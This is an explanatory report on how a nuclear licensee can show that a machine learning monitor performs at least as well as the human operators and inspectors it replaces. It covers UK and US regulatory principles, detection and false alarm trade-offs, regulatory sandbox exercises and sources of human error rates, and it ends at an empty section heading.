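# Showing that automated monitoring of a nuclear facility is at least as good as human monitoring

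## Who and what watches a nuclear facility today

A nuclear facility is a site that produces power from nuclear fuel, or that makes, stores, reprocesses or disposes of nuclear material. Monitoring it means watching its equipment, buildings and radiation levels for signs that something has gone wrong or soon will. People do much of this work with the help of instruments. Parts of it can now be done by machine learning (ML) models, which are software that developers fit to example data instead of writing out rules for its behaviour. An operator that wants to give one of these parts to a model has to show that the model will do it at least as well as people did.

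In the UK, the licensee is the organisation that holds the licence to run the facility, and it has the prime responsibility for safety. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a report by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), adds that the licensee remains legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the software. The safety case is the licensee's documented argument, with evidence, that the facility or a change to it is safe enough. "Safe enough" means that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this test, the licensee must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

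### The people

A power reactor has a control-room crew on shift at all hours. The operators scan displays of pressure, temperature, flow, water level and reactor power, compare related readings, and answer alarms. Most alarms are already simple automation. When a reading crosses a set limit, a light comes on and a horn sounds. The crew then has to work out what the alarm means, which is harder when one fault sets off dozens of alarms together.

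Field operators walk the plant on regular rounds. They read local gauges, check oil levels and look for leaks. They also notice many things that no instrument records, such as a pump that sounds wrong or a smell of hot insulation. Posted watches, such as fire watches, stay in one place to look out for one hazard.

Inspectors read test data, often on a tight schedule while the reactor is shut down for refuelling. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for the power industry, describes one such job. The steel lid of a pressurised water reactor has 60 to 80 small openings for the tubes through which operators control the reaction. A probe sends ultrasound into the metal around each opening, and an analyst checks the echoes for signs of cracks. The data for one lid would stretch for about four miles, and any part that deserves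 a second look would cover about a quarter of an inch. Reading the data takes an estimated 90 minutes per opening, according to a laboratory report for the US regulator that EPRI Journal cites, so one lid takes 90 to 120 hours.

"As good as the people" means something different for each of these jobs. A field operator sees each pump for a few seconds every few hours, so a leak that starts just after one round may continue until the next. An ultrasonic record doesn't change while the analyst studies it, so the main danger is that nobody notices a crack.

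### Automatic protection

Designers rely on the automatic protection system, not on any of these people, to catch a fast accident, and that system does not need to learn. Several separate sensors measure the same quantity, such as coolant pressure, and a circuit compares each reading with a preset limit. When enough readings cross the limit (commonly two out of four), the system trips the reactor. In a pressurised water reactor, it cuts the power that holds up the control rods, which then fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

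An engineer can read that rule, trace the limit back to a calculation of what the fuel can withstand, and test the circuit by feeding it a false signal. An ML model's behaviour depends on a large set of fitted numbers instead of a readable rule, so people learn about it mostly by trying the model on data.

The trip limits lie well outside normal operation to avoid needless reactor shutdowns. Problems such as worn bearings, drifting sensors and growing cracks in welds can therefore continue for months without causing a trip. People watch for these problems, and developers offer ML monitors mostly for this task.

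### How an ML monitor works

A cooling pump, for example, may have sensors for temperature, flow and vibration. Before the monitor goes into service, its developers fit a model to months of readings taken while the pump was healthy. The model can then estimate what the bearing temperature should be from the other readings. In service, the software calculates a score, which is the size of the difference between the estimated and measured temperatures. When the score passes a threshold that people have chosen, the software issues an alert and someone investigates.

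The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) describes a similar system that researchers built for the core-cooling sensors of ETRR-2, an Egyptian research reactor. They trained one neural network (a model made of many simple connected units) for each signal. A wide gap between a signal and its network's estimate points to a faulty sensor, and the system can use the estimate in place of the bad reading.

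The other way to build a monitor is to train it on labelled examples. Developers give the learning algorithm weld images that experts have marked as sound or flawed, and it fits the relation between image and label. The trained model then scores unmarked images by how strongly they resemble the flawed ones. Flawed examples are scarce because manufacturers of nuclear components make few bad welds. For the reactor lids, EPRI's developers used data from cancelled or decommissioned components and added virtual flaws to widen the range.

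A model of normal behaviour can be built without examples of faults, but it will flag anything unusual, including a harmless change in how the crew runs the pump. A model trained on labelled flaws is less likely to flag harmless oddities, but it may miss a kind of flaw that was absent from its examples.

Another choice is whether the model keeps learning while in use. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, says that the licensee would then have to show that every possible change in the model's behaviour is safe, and judges this infeasible in most cases. EPRI froze its lid-inspection model after qualification so that the same data always gives the same output.

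### Detections, misses and false alarms

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one. This table illustrates the possibilities with invented figures for 10,000 readings from a piece of equipment, 100 of them taken while it had a fault.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** (100 readings) | Detection: 70 | Miss: 30 |
| **No fault** (9,900 readings) | False alarm: 99 | Correctly no alert: 9,801 |

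The detection rate is the share of real faults that the monitor catches, here 70 out of 100, or 70%, and the other 30 are misses. The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free readings that set off an alert, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Engineers also state this rate per unit of time, which is closer to what a crew would experience. At one reading a minute, a 1% rate means about 14 false alarms a day.

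If the engineers lower the threshold so that a smaller score triggers an alert, the monitor might catch 90 faulty readings instead of 70, but somebody would have to deal with 990 false alarms instead of 99. The share of alerts that are real would fall from 41% to 8%. Raising the threshold does the reverse. With a given model and given data, the engineers can only trade misses against false alarms. To reduce both, they need a better model or better measurements.

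A detection rate means very little without a false alarm rate. A monitor that raised an alert at every reading would detect every fault, but it would also raise a false alarm at every normal reading. People have different thresholds too. One field operator may report every odd noise, while another waits until they are sure. A fair comparison needs both rates for the automated monitor and for the people doing the same job.

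Where to set the alert threshold depends on the possible consequences of a miss and on who has to deal with the alerts. *AI in Action*, a set of EPRI slides (Czeszumska, 2026), lists setting thresholds as a separate step in using a tool that looks for defects in concrete. For reactor lids, EPRI tuned the model to favor detection, and in field trials it still flagged only about 3% of the data. On a four-mile record, that leaves the analyst about 630 feet to review, nearly all of it showing sound metal. An analyst can handle that many false alarms during an inspection, but a control-room crew could not handle a comparable rate while running a reactor.

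### Extra check, adviser, replacement

The same model can have very different consequences depending on its role. As an extra check, it runs while the crew and field operators continue their usual scans and rounds, so its alerts only add to what they would have found. As an adviser, it informs a person's decision, for instance by pointing to the part of a record to read first or suggesting a diagnosis. As a replacement, it does a task that people have stopped doing.

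The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a finer scale, which the IAEA adopts. Level 0 means no AI. At level 1 AI assists human decisions, at level 2 it augments them, at level 3 it decides under human supervision, and at level 4 it decides with no human intervention. The scale covers who makes the decision, but who else is still monitoring the plant matters just as much for a safety case. If the AI is an extra check, a fault it misses leaves the plant no worse off than before, provided that people have not begun to rely on it, but if it has replaced an existing check, the fault continues until it becomes apparent some other way.

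Some systems fill more than one role. An analyst who reads only the 3% of an ultrasonic record that a model has flagged uses the model's output as advice on that 3%, but the model has replaced the analyst for the other 97%, regardless of how the procedure classifies the model.

### What plants use in 2026

The IAEA wrote in 2025 that most proposed applications of AI at nuclear power plants were still in pilot phases. In April 2026, ONR, citing the IAEA, found "only limited examples" of operational deployment, and even fewer where AI supports a safety-related function.

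The best-documented case is the lid inspection. Vattenfall, a Swedish utility, used EPRI's model in two consecutive outages at its Ringhals plant to make the first pass through all the ultrasonic data. Sweden's qualification body had first tried the method on mockups, which are pieces of metal with known flaws. Inspectors could study some of the mockups beforehand, and the rest were kept for a blind test. The model had to find every flaw in the blind mockups before any analyst could look at the data. It did, and every analyst who then took the test with its help passed. In the first outage the analysts did not trust the model and reviewed all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the utility relied on it from the start. EPRI Journal calls this the first AI application in a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval.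 The account comes from EPRI, which developed the model, and it omits the number of flaws in the blind test, which is needed to turn the perfect score into a reliability figure.

Equipment monitoring is the other established use. The IAEA describes analysts who review alerts from anomaly-detection models with operations and engineering staff, and reports that some utilities now maintain certain equipment based on its measured condition instead of on a fixed schedule. In July 2026 the software company Nuclearn (2026) announced a product that combines sensor trends with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, and said it was already in use at several plants. These claims come from a vendor's press release and deserve some caution. In both cases, people use the model's output as advice and make the decisions themselves.

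Much larger numbers are reported for AI in the nuclear industry, but most of them cover something other than plant monitoring. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consultancy ScottMadden, tracks more than 60 deployments at US plants, including document search, outage planning and corrective action (the handling of reported problems) as well as equipment reliability. Roughly 60% of them are in active use with no quantified operating benefit. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes an assistant that retrieves records. *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* (Dalton, 2026) reports that the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry safety group, had an AI-assisted system in use at more than 400 reactors by the end of 2025. The system follows about 60 indicators, such as whether maintenance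 backlogs are growing, and provides a view of each plant every quarter. It may well identify a plant in slow decline, but it will not catch a leak on the night it happens.

Other kinds of ML monitoring remain proposals or trials. Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR worked with licensees and other regulators to examine two of them, reading weld radiographs and sorting intermediate-level radioactive waste from low-level waste. It found no fundamental reason why either should be incompatible with UK regulation, but left open whether a detailed design could meet the safety requirements. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an OECD body, brought regulators, operators and developers together to consider a system that detects anomalies in live plant data. The case was hypothetical, according to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Utilities already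 use anomaly detection to plan maintenance, but the group had to consider a safety case that relies on it. For uses with high safety consequences, they wanted other layers of protection behind the model. One option, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), was to keep the AI as a secondary analysis alongside conventional methods, which is the extra-check role.

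The IAEA reports that developers tried a control-room fault-detection aid on a full-scope simulator, a working replica of the room, where an assessment of crew performance gave positive results. None of the plant deployments above takes over the work of a control-room operator, a field operator or a posted watch. The closest available tool is a camera system from EPRI (2025) that reads analogue gauges. EPRI suggests that it could replace walkdowns, and invites plants to try it in the field. It could replace the gauge reading, but not the other work a field operator does on the same walk, such as noticing the smell of hot insulation.

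## What regulators ask of a machine that takes over monitoring

UK law doesn't specify how well an ML monitor must perform. The closest thing to a standard is a comment in a table in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a research report by Adelard. The table lists ways ML might affect ONR's safety assessment principles, which guide inspectors in judging safety cases. Principle ESS.3 calls for adequate means to monitor the state of a facility, and to take any necessary safety action, in normal operation, faults, accidents and severe accidents. Adelard comments that a licensee would need to show that a new monitoring system is "at least as good as existing human performed tasks, and probably better".

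The comment lists the usual benefits of automation: quicker response, better concentration on repetitive and tedious tasks, and the ability to handle more detail than a person can. Adelard warns that the case may be hard to make unless the licensee can show that these benefits are consistent and reliable, and that they support the people still involved.

Adelard does not define those words, but I can illustrate what they may mean with an invented example. Suppose a monitor reports coolant leaks ten minutes before the crew would notice them. The benefit is consistent if the monitor keeps that lead at low power and with a sensor out of service, as well as under test conditions. The benefit is reliable if the monitor reports nearly every leak, since the average lead is calculated only from the leaks it reports. The monitor supports the crew if they can tell from the alert where to look.

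ONR's principle on user interfaces, EHF.7, is more specific about support. Operators should get a conspicuous early warning and unambiguous information, and the interface should help them diagnose the problem and choose what to do. Adelard thought some of this would be very hard for an ML system to provide consistently. For example, a model of normal behaviour may warn early that a pump is behaving oddly without indicating the cause.

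ESS.3 also covers accidents, during which the people who now monitor the plant would keep monitoring it. Adelard notes that some ML may suit only some plant conditions. A licensee that has tested its monitor only in normal operation therefore has to explain who or what will monitor the plant in other conditions.

### Where the comparison comes from

ESS.3 does not mention human performance. Adelard's comparison makes sense because existing safety cases rely on people to notice certain problems, and a system that replaces those people must notice the same problems. Adelard also suggests that any assumption about human performance could become the benchmark for the model, although people may perform better or worse than a safety case assumes.

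The comment has no legal force. UK law mostly sets the result a licensee must achieve and leaves the method to the licensee. The principles are guidance for ONR's inspectors, and Adelard's comments are advice to ONR on how that guidance might apply to ML. A licensee can argue its case another way, though an inspector will probably still want to know how the model compares with the people it replaces.

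The principles may also change. New Civil Engineer reported in September 2025 that ONR was reviewing them with the industry, according to *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a short notice on the website of the campaign group Salisbury CND.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Under principle EHF.2, designers should depend as little as possible on human action to keep a plant safe or return it to safety, and should justify which safety actions they give to people and which to equipment. Adelard singled out EHF.2 as the human-factors principle that ML might challenge, because its preference for equipment may rest on a hidden assumption that equipment is more trustworthy than people. That assumption is fair for a circuit that trips the reactor at a fixed pressure, but the licensee has to prove it for an ML model that takes over monitoring.

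Adelard describes three options. The model could do the task without human action. It could do the task with a person overseeing it as a backup, which may go against the principle but lets the licensee build confidence in the model. Or the licensee could keep a person on the task, even with a model available, because the person is more reliable or because nobody can show that the model is at least as good.

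Human backup builds confidence only if incidents occur while the person is there, and Adelard acknowledges that there may be too few to learn from. If a pump develops a real fault once every four years (an invented figure), a year of supervised running will most likely include none. The licensee would learn how often the system raises false alarms, but almost nothing about how often it misses faults.

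The rule of keeping human monitors when evidence is lacking puts the burden of proof on the model's developers. If the model is better than people but its developers can't demonstrate it, the plant forgoes a safety improvement. The rule still makes sense because engineers have decades of experience with human error and have designed plants around it, whereas ML can fail in less predictable ways.

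The amount of proof should depend on the job. Adelard sketched a scale of "assurance challenge" from 1 to 4, with 4 the hardest, and marked it as illustrative only. This table combines the scale with Adelard's examples.

| Safety criticality | Advises an operator | Advises, and acts under supervision | Acts alone for part of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 1: video feed with added personnel data | 2 | 3: exploratory rover |
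| **Medium** | 2: alerts about unusual behaviour in process vessels | 3: choice of which video feed the operator sees | 4: autonomous crane |
| **High** | 3: alarm for possible faults in the core | 4: control system that needs authorisation for key decisions | 4: autonomous protection system |

The scale probably underrates monitoring systems. It counts any system that only sends alerts as advice and, like the US scale of AI levels, leaves out who else is still watching. An operator can reject a false alert, but has no alert to review when the system misses a problem. A model that has replaced the only other check therefore needs stronger evidence than its place in the "advises" column suggests.

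### Why a simpler method will not do

Under Principle ESS.21, designers of safety systems should avoid complexity, make the system fail safe, and include a means of revealing internal faults as they occur. If complexity is unavoidable, the safety case should examine the relevant scientific and technical issues in full. For an ML system, Adelard takes this to include the reasons for choosing particular ML techniques and the reasons the licensee could not get the same function more simply without ML.

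An ML monitor therefore has to be compared with both the people who do the job now and the best simple instrument that could do it. For a cooling pump, that instrument might be an ordinary alarm set to go off at a lower bearing temperature. If the alarm would catch the same worn bearings at about the same time, it is not enough for the model to outperform the field operators.

The case for using the model is stronger when a fault shows up only in the relation between readings. A bearing temperature that is normal at full load may be too high at half load, and a fixed limit set for full load will miss the fault. An engineer could write a rule for two readings, but one for thirty readings that all affect each other would be much harder to write.

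ESS.21 covers safety systems, the equipment that protects the plant when there is a fault, so it may not apply to a monitor that only helps to plan maintenance. Adelard reaches much the same conclusion through ALARP. Novelty and complexity bring their own risks, so the licensee will very likely have to show that it needs the AI component. These risks are also a good reason to ask for "probably better", because a model that only matches human monitors needs some other benefit to offset them.

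A monitor is harder to make fail-safe than a trip circuit. A trip circuit that loses power shuts the reactor down, but a monitor that malfunctions may stop raising alerts, which looks the same to the crew as a healthy plant.

### Two kinds of evidence

ONR expects two kinds of evidence for software in safety-critical parts of a plant, and the industry calls this the two-legged approach. Production excellence is evidence that the developers followed accepted design standards, ran a modern quality management system and tested every function. For independent confidence-building, people outside the development team check the finished software, the process that produced it and the testing. Sweden's qualification body did part of this when it withheld blind mockups to test the reactor-lid model.

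Neither leg compares the model with people, but both affect how credible the comparison is. Suppose a supplier reports that its monitor caught 95 of 100 faults and that a crew caught 90. An independent team might then discover that the supplier had tuned the alert threshold on the same 100 faults. The monitor's apparent advantage could disappear on 100 new faults.

Adelard found both legs hard to apply to ML. A checker can compare conventional software with its specification, but part of an ML model's specification is implicit in its training data, and Adelard did not settle how to check the model against that part. It is also unclear what "complete" checking means for a model with far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Standards for ML are relatively new, so it is uncertain how much a developer proves by following them.

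Some of the difficulty predates ML. Adelard found at least three interpretations of how the legs fit together. On one, each leg is enough by itself to show that the system is fit for use. On another, the developers' evidence shows this and the independent team looks for its weak points. On a third, production excellence covers only the quality of the development work, and the independent team has to show that the system is fit for use.

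Adelard also found little theory to connect a technique, such as automated code analysis, with how often the whole system will fail. It advised ONR to consider replacing the two legs with more detailed arguments about the properties a system must have, such as timing and reliability. Such arguments would suit a comparison with human monitoring much better, because people as well as machines have a detection rate and a detection delay, while coding standards apply only to software.

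### Pass marks in mock safety cases

Regulators and companies have tried out these arguments on mock safety cases, in exercises called sandboxes. The UK's first sandbox covered AI for structural inspection and for a robot in a sealed glovebox. ONR and the Environment Agency reported on it in 2023 in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, which is named after the grant that funded the work. ONR's second sandbox was the one on weld radiographs and nuclear waste. Both reports state that their findings are not formal regulatory positions. The participants discussed designs and evidence but did not run a model alongside people to compare what each missed.

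In each UK sandbox exercise, the case for the system rested on the same three claims: the developers have defined the requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them. The comparison with human monitoring belongs in the requirements, and the exercises show that it is easy to get wrong.

In the 2023 exercise, human inspectors who had modelling to help them had a probability of detection of around 90%. The participants considered a model that would recommend places to inspect, and a version with more authority, under which inspectors would skip any place the model ruled out. They thought skipping inspections might still be ALARP if inspectors used the time elsewhere or avoided an unnecessary radiation dose.

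The ALARP test is looser than the comparison in Adelard's comment on ESS.3, which compares the machine with people doing the same task, because ALARP allows a licensee to consider all the relevant risks together. A model that found slightly fewer defects than inspectors but kept them out of a high-radiation area might pass the ALARP test and fail the task comparison. A licensee making this argument should state the shortfall and weigh it against the radiation dose avoided.

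For weld radiographs, the target was a 90% probability of detecting serious defects, at a 95% confidence level. The developers would need enough test results to be 95% confident that the model's true detection rate is at least 90%. ONR describes this as the current industry standard, but it does not measure the performance of the radiographers whose first look the model would replace. If they find a hypothetical 96% of serious defects, a model that just reaches the target would miss more than twice as many. The radiographers would catch few of the model's misses, because they would examine every image in which it found a serious defect but only a sample of those it cleared.

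The developers also trained and tested these models only on images of defects. Such a test can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm on sound welds, which are the majority.

In the waste-sorting example, the people who now sort the waste send no items to the wrong category, according to ONR, because they combine careful inspection with gamma-radiation checks. The model detects about 80% of the items it should, but that figure covers only one step and can't be compared with an error count for the whole process. In the proposed design, a gamma detector would check the items the model picked out, which should expose its false alarms. In its description, ONR does not explain what would catch an item the model missed.

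Another waste model would estimate how runny sludge is from the way samples drop. Its preliminary target is to assess at least two out of every three drops correctly. This low target fits the model's limited role of advising a qualified person, who decides how far to fill the container.

### When nobody can put a number on reliability

The participants in the 2023 sandbox did not think a numerical reliability claim could be made for an AI component. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade for the reliability of protective equipment, had also failed. The participants doubted that a test result, such as 90 flaws found out of 100, could by itself support a claim about how the model would perform in the plant. Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advised users to assume that it will happen (a probability of 1).

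Taken literally, this rules out replacement, because a safety case that assumes the monitor always fails cannot also credit it with doing a field operator's job. The participants' answer was to judge the whole system that contains the AI. For a cooling pump, that system could be the model, a fixed temperature alarm and a weekly visit. The licensee would compare this combination with the present rounds, and would also need to show that the alarm and the visit can keep the plant safe when the model fails.

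The participants thought it would be difficult to train a model to recognise the failure of its own camera or lighting, so they recommended conventional, non-AI backup for those failures. They also wanted licensees to introduce AI in phases, starting with advisory uses and with equipment that has no safety significance. The inspection systems they outlined ranged from a model that gives a panel of experts evidence to one that makes continuous decisions without review, and only the unreviewed model would fully replace human judgement.

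By 2026 Adelard had written two more reports for ONR, and the position had softened a little. According to ONR's summary, this research still found no suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but concluded that plants could use AI in many applications alongside other technology. ONR also now sees signs that a suitable system design may make it possible to demonstrate safety adequately in some applications.

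The mock case closest to live monitoring was the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA)'s anomaly detector, in a sandbox called RegLab. About 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025 to discuss it. NEA's account of the workshop lists four purposes for the system: to detect faults early, manage changing plant risk, schedule maintenance according to risk, and justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

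Those purposes need very different amounts of evidence. Early detection adds to the plant's existing protection, as long as people keep up their own checks. Running closer to the limits relies on the monitor's performance in place of some of the safety margin, so a miss would leave less time and room for recovery. Nuclear News reports that the participants insisted most firmly on diverse and redundant barriers for this second purpose. One suggestion was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physics model.

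The participants also wanted an AI system to give reasons that an auditor could check, but they did not consider this enough for uses with high safety consequences. An explanation can show an engineer which readings led to an alert, but it is much less useful when a fault produces no alert, because there is nothing to explain.

RegLab supports Adelard's approach on human performance. The participants noted that the nuclear industry already knows a great deal about how people make decisions in operation, and thought this knowledge could be the basis for what to expect of AI. They did not set a pass mark, and technical justification remained an open problem. A follow-up workshop in Korea in May 2026 compared supervised with fully autonomous AI in maintenance planning. Its report is still to come, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

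Throughout the system's life, the licensee needs to maintain the evidence that the system will continue to meet its requirements. ONR's second sandbox found that a planned upgrade, or an unplanned change in the data, could invalidate the original evidence. Only some changes require a full retest, so the licensee needs a procedure for identifying them. A model moved to a different application needs a new assessment, even if its function is similar. ONR also suggests strict controls during early use, which the licensee could relax as it learns how often the model is wrong.

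### The American test

In September 2024 ONR and the nuclear regulators of the United States and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. As ONR summarises it, the paper sets out high-level principles on human and organisational factors, system design, lifecycle management, documentation of the safety argument and the use of existing engineering practice. It sorts AI applications into four categories by their autonomy and the significance of a failure, much as Adelard's scale does. ONR's summary does not mention comparison with human performance. Each country still applies its own legal requirements.

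In the United States, an important rule is 10 CFR 50.59, which determines when a reactor operator may change its plant or procedures without first getting a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operator compares the change with the plant as described in its final safety analysis report. The version of the rule that the NRC adopted in 1999 has eight criteria, and the operator must apply for approval if the change meets any of them.

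Four of the criteria cover more than minimal increases in the frequency of accidents analysed in the report, the consequences of those accidents, the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction, and the consequences of such a malfunction. Two more cover the possibility of an accident of a different type or a malfunction with a different result. The others cover the design limits for the barriers that hold back radioactive material, and changes to the report's calculation methods.

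An operator might want a model to replace human rounds on three cooling pumps. If the safety analysis relies on those rounds to catch leaks, the operator has to judge whether the switch would more than minimally increase the likelihood of a pump failure. This standard is close to requiring that the model be at least as good as the people it replaces. If the safety analysis report neither describes nor relies on the rounds, the rule may not apply to them, however useful they are.

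The criterion about a different result may cause more difficulty. A field operator who overlooks a worn bearing on one of three pumps may still notice wear on the next. A model that cannot detect that kind of wear could miss it on all three, and the pumps might then fail together even though the safety analysis considered the loss of only one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it has long complicated the move from analogue to digital equipment. In 2018 the NRC issued guidance that allows licensees to address the problem, outside the main reactor protection systems, with a qualitative assessment of the design, the quality of the development process and operating experience. A new ML monitor would have little operating experience to support such an assessment.

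Unlike Adelard's reading of the UK principles, 10 CFR 50.59 does not require a change to be an improvement, and the operator does not have to show that a simpler method would fail, so a monitor that only matched human monitoring could pass. If a monitor met one of the criteria, the NRC would have to review it before the operator could use it, though it would not necessarily be unsafe. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, so an operator should check the current text before relying on the 1999 criteria.

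## Measuring the people and setting the pass mark

"At least as good as the people" is too vague to test until the licensee specifies which people, measures how well they do, and decides how large a shortfall would count as failure. Any of these choices can change whether the model passes, so the licensee should make them before anyone sees the model's results.

### One operator or the whole crew

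A second operator in the control room may catch a fault that the first has missed. This helps less if both are likely to miss the same fault for the same reason, such as a badly placed display. Analysts call this dependence. A 2009 NRC training course gives the formulas for it from SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error at US plants. If an operator working alone misses a fault with probability P, the probability that a second operator misses it after the first has is (1 + P)/2 under high dependence, (1 + 6P)/7 under moderate dependence and (1 + 19P)/20 under low dependence. This table applies the formulas to operators who each miss 1% of faults when working alone.

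| Dependence | Second operator also misses the fault | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Low** | 6% | 0.06% |
| **Moderate** | 15% | 0.15% |
| **High** | 51% | 0.5% |
| **Complete** | 100% | 1% |

A model that misses 0.3% of faults would do better than the single operator or a highly dependent pair, but worse than a pair with moderate or low dependence. So whether the model passes can depend on an analyst's opinion of how two operators work together.

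In SPAR-H, analysts judge how dependent two checks are by whether the same crew makes both, how far apart they are in time and place, and whether anything new draws attention to the fault. Two checks by one crew at the same time and place have complete dependence, so the second adds nothing. A check by a different crew some time later has low dependence on the first.

*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang et al., 2021) gives some evidence for this pessimism about colleagues. In simulator sessions with Korean crews, operators' checks on their own and each other's work failed to correct between 50% and 90% of errors, depending on the task. The method described in the paper also assumes, without data, that a check by the next shift fails 5% of the time. This figure matches the result of the low-dependence formula when P is close to zero. An analyst who starts from a 1% miss rate and credits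 both kinds of check gets a rate of 0.025% to 0.045%, with most of the reduction coming from the assumed 5%.

Using the best operator as the comparator has two problems, although the plant could in theory give that person the job. Even a truly outstanding operator works only some of the shifts, and a test may not identify who the best operator is. Suppose ten operators all detect 80% of faults in the long run, and each is given 20 faults to find. There is about an even chance that at least one will score 19 or 20 by luck. A licensee that used this score as its baseline would be requiring the model to beat a detection rate that none of the operators can sustain.

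The whole crew is usually the right choice, because the existing safety case relies on the crew, with its alarms, second checks and later rounds. The licensee should therefore compare the present arrangement with the one that would exist after the change, including whatever checks remain. A field operator who overlooks a leak on the midnight round may find it on the four o'clock round, but if the model has replaced both rounds, there will be no later round to catch a leak the model missed.

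### Where the human figures come from

Human reliability analysis is the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people fail at a task. *P-203*, a later NRC course (Boring and Gertman, 2016), uses an engineering standard's definition, which lets analysts estimate the probabilities of failure from "data, models, or expert judgment". A licensee that takes a figure from the literature needs to know which of the three the figure came from.

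The classic method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* contains its tables of error probabilities. THERP is unusually relevant to monitoring because it covers deviant displays, readings that have moved away from normal without setting off an alarm. A 1980 draft published by the NRC treats one operator and two operators separately. Its chapter on inspection walks covers the time between walks, extra walks in a shift, special instructions and the use of a checklist. A licensee has to settle the same details before it can describe what its field operators do now.

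Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), a set of lecture slides, quotes one of the 1980 figures, a 1% chance that an operator fails to recognise that an item in front of them has the wrong status. Much of THERP is based on its authors' judgement, and they gave each estimate an error factor to show its uncertainty. Analysts multiply and divide the estimate by this factor to get the upper and lower bounds. An error factor of 3 would turn 1% into a range from about 0.3% to 3%.

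SPAR-H also starts from 1% for any task that involves diagnosis, and has no separate category for noticing. The analyst then multiplies this figure by factors for the working conditions. High stress doubles it. A good interface halves it, a poor one multiplies it by 10, and a missing or misleading one multiplies it by 50. The estimate for one task can therefore range from 0.5% to 50% depending on the interface alone.

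The NRC's newer family of methods is called IDHEAS. According to the NRC, a structured panel estimated the error probabilities for the version that covers faults at a running plant. To support another version, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra collected results from nuclear plants, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, along with expert judgement, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. They acknowledge that many conventional methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect regulatory decisions.

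#### Counting errors in simulators

Crews train regularly in full-scale simulators, where an instructor can count both successes and failures. SACADA, the NRC's database of these results, held about 25,000 of them by 2018 (Chang and Franklin, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*, 2018). Instructors describe the conditions of each task before the crew attempts it, then record whether the performance was satisfactory. For HuREX, SACADA's Korean counterpart, analysts study videos and logs of the sessions.

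Kim and colleagues compared several estimates for one emergency, in which the steam generators lose their water supply and the crew has to cool the core another way. A technical advisor watches a computer display and must notice when part of it turns from green to red. One analyst found 155 attempts at monitoring under the same or similar conditions among about 18,000 SACADA results. Two of them failed, an error probability of 1.3%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 4.6%. A second analysis used only results from identical conditions and gave 0.33%.

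Three analyses of SACADA data produced error probabilities of 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1% for the whole emergency task. The analysts chose different records, and one divided the task into 11 steps while the other two used three. Because experts' estimates from the same database can differ by a factor of three, a licensee shouldn't claim that its model beats people by 20%.

The HuREX figure for gathering information is much lower, at 0.043%, or about 0.19% when operators also have urgent extra work. But it covers tasks such as checking whether a valve is open after a supervisor has asked. The technical advisor had to notice a change while also attending to other work, which is closer to the job an ML monitor would take over. A licensee that used 0.043% as its baseline would be comparing the model with people who had been told what to check.

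| What the person must do | Error probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the wrong status of an item in view (THERP, 1980 draft) | 1% | Largely judgement |
| Diagnose a problem in ordinary conditions (SPAR-H) | 1% | Standard starting value |
| Notice a change on a safety display (SACADA) | 1.3%, or 0.33% | Simulator counts |
| Gather information as a procedure requires (HuREX) | 0.043%, or about 0.19% with urgent extra work | Simulator counts |
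| Correct the previous shift's error | 5% | Assumption |

Simulator figures also need adjustment before they can describe a real plant. Chang and Franklin point out that stress, crew make-up and the definition of success may all differ between a simulator and a plant. Simulator crews also know a fault is coming, unlike an operator on a quiet night shift. Plants contribute to SACADA voluntarily, according to the NRC, so the crews in it may not be typical.

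#### Plant records

Records of real events avoid the artificiality of a simulator, but they rarely show how often people succeeded. The NRC's HERA database, which ran until 2011, held about 20 such events. Chang and Franklin explain that analysts selected them because people had performed poorly. Nobody had counted how often other crews handled the same situations well, so analysts could not calculate an error probability.

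Such records are still useful for choosing what to test. During a fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina in 2010, operators failed to monitor important indications effectively, according to Boring and Gertman. They were dealing with the fire and a disturbance in the reactor at the same time. A comparison limited to calm shifts would miss this weakness, which an ML monitor might not share.

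Adelard saw the human error figure in the licensee's safety case as a possible benchmark. That figure can set too lenient a pass mark, because safety analysts often overstate human error to be cautious. Suppose the safety case assumes that field operators miss 10% of leaks, when they really miss 2%. A model that misses 5% would easily pass, despite missing more than twice as many leaks as the operators do.

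#### A trial at the plant

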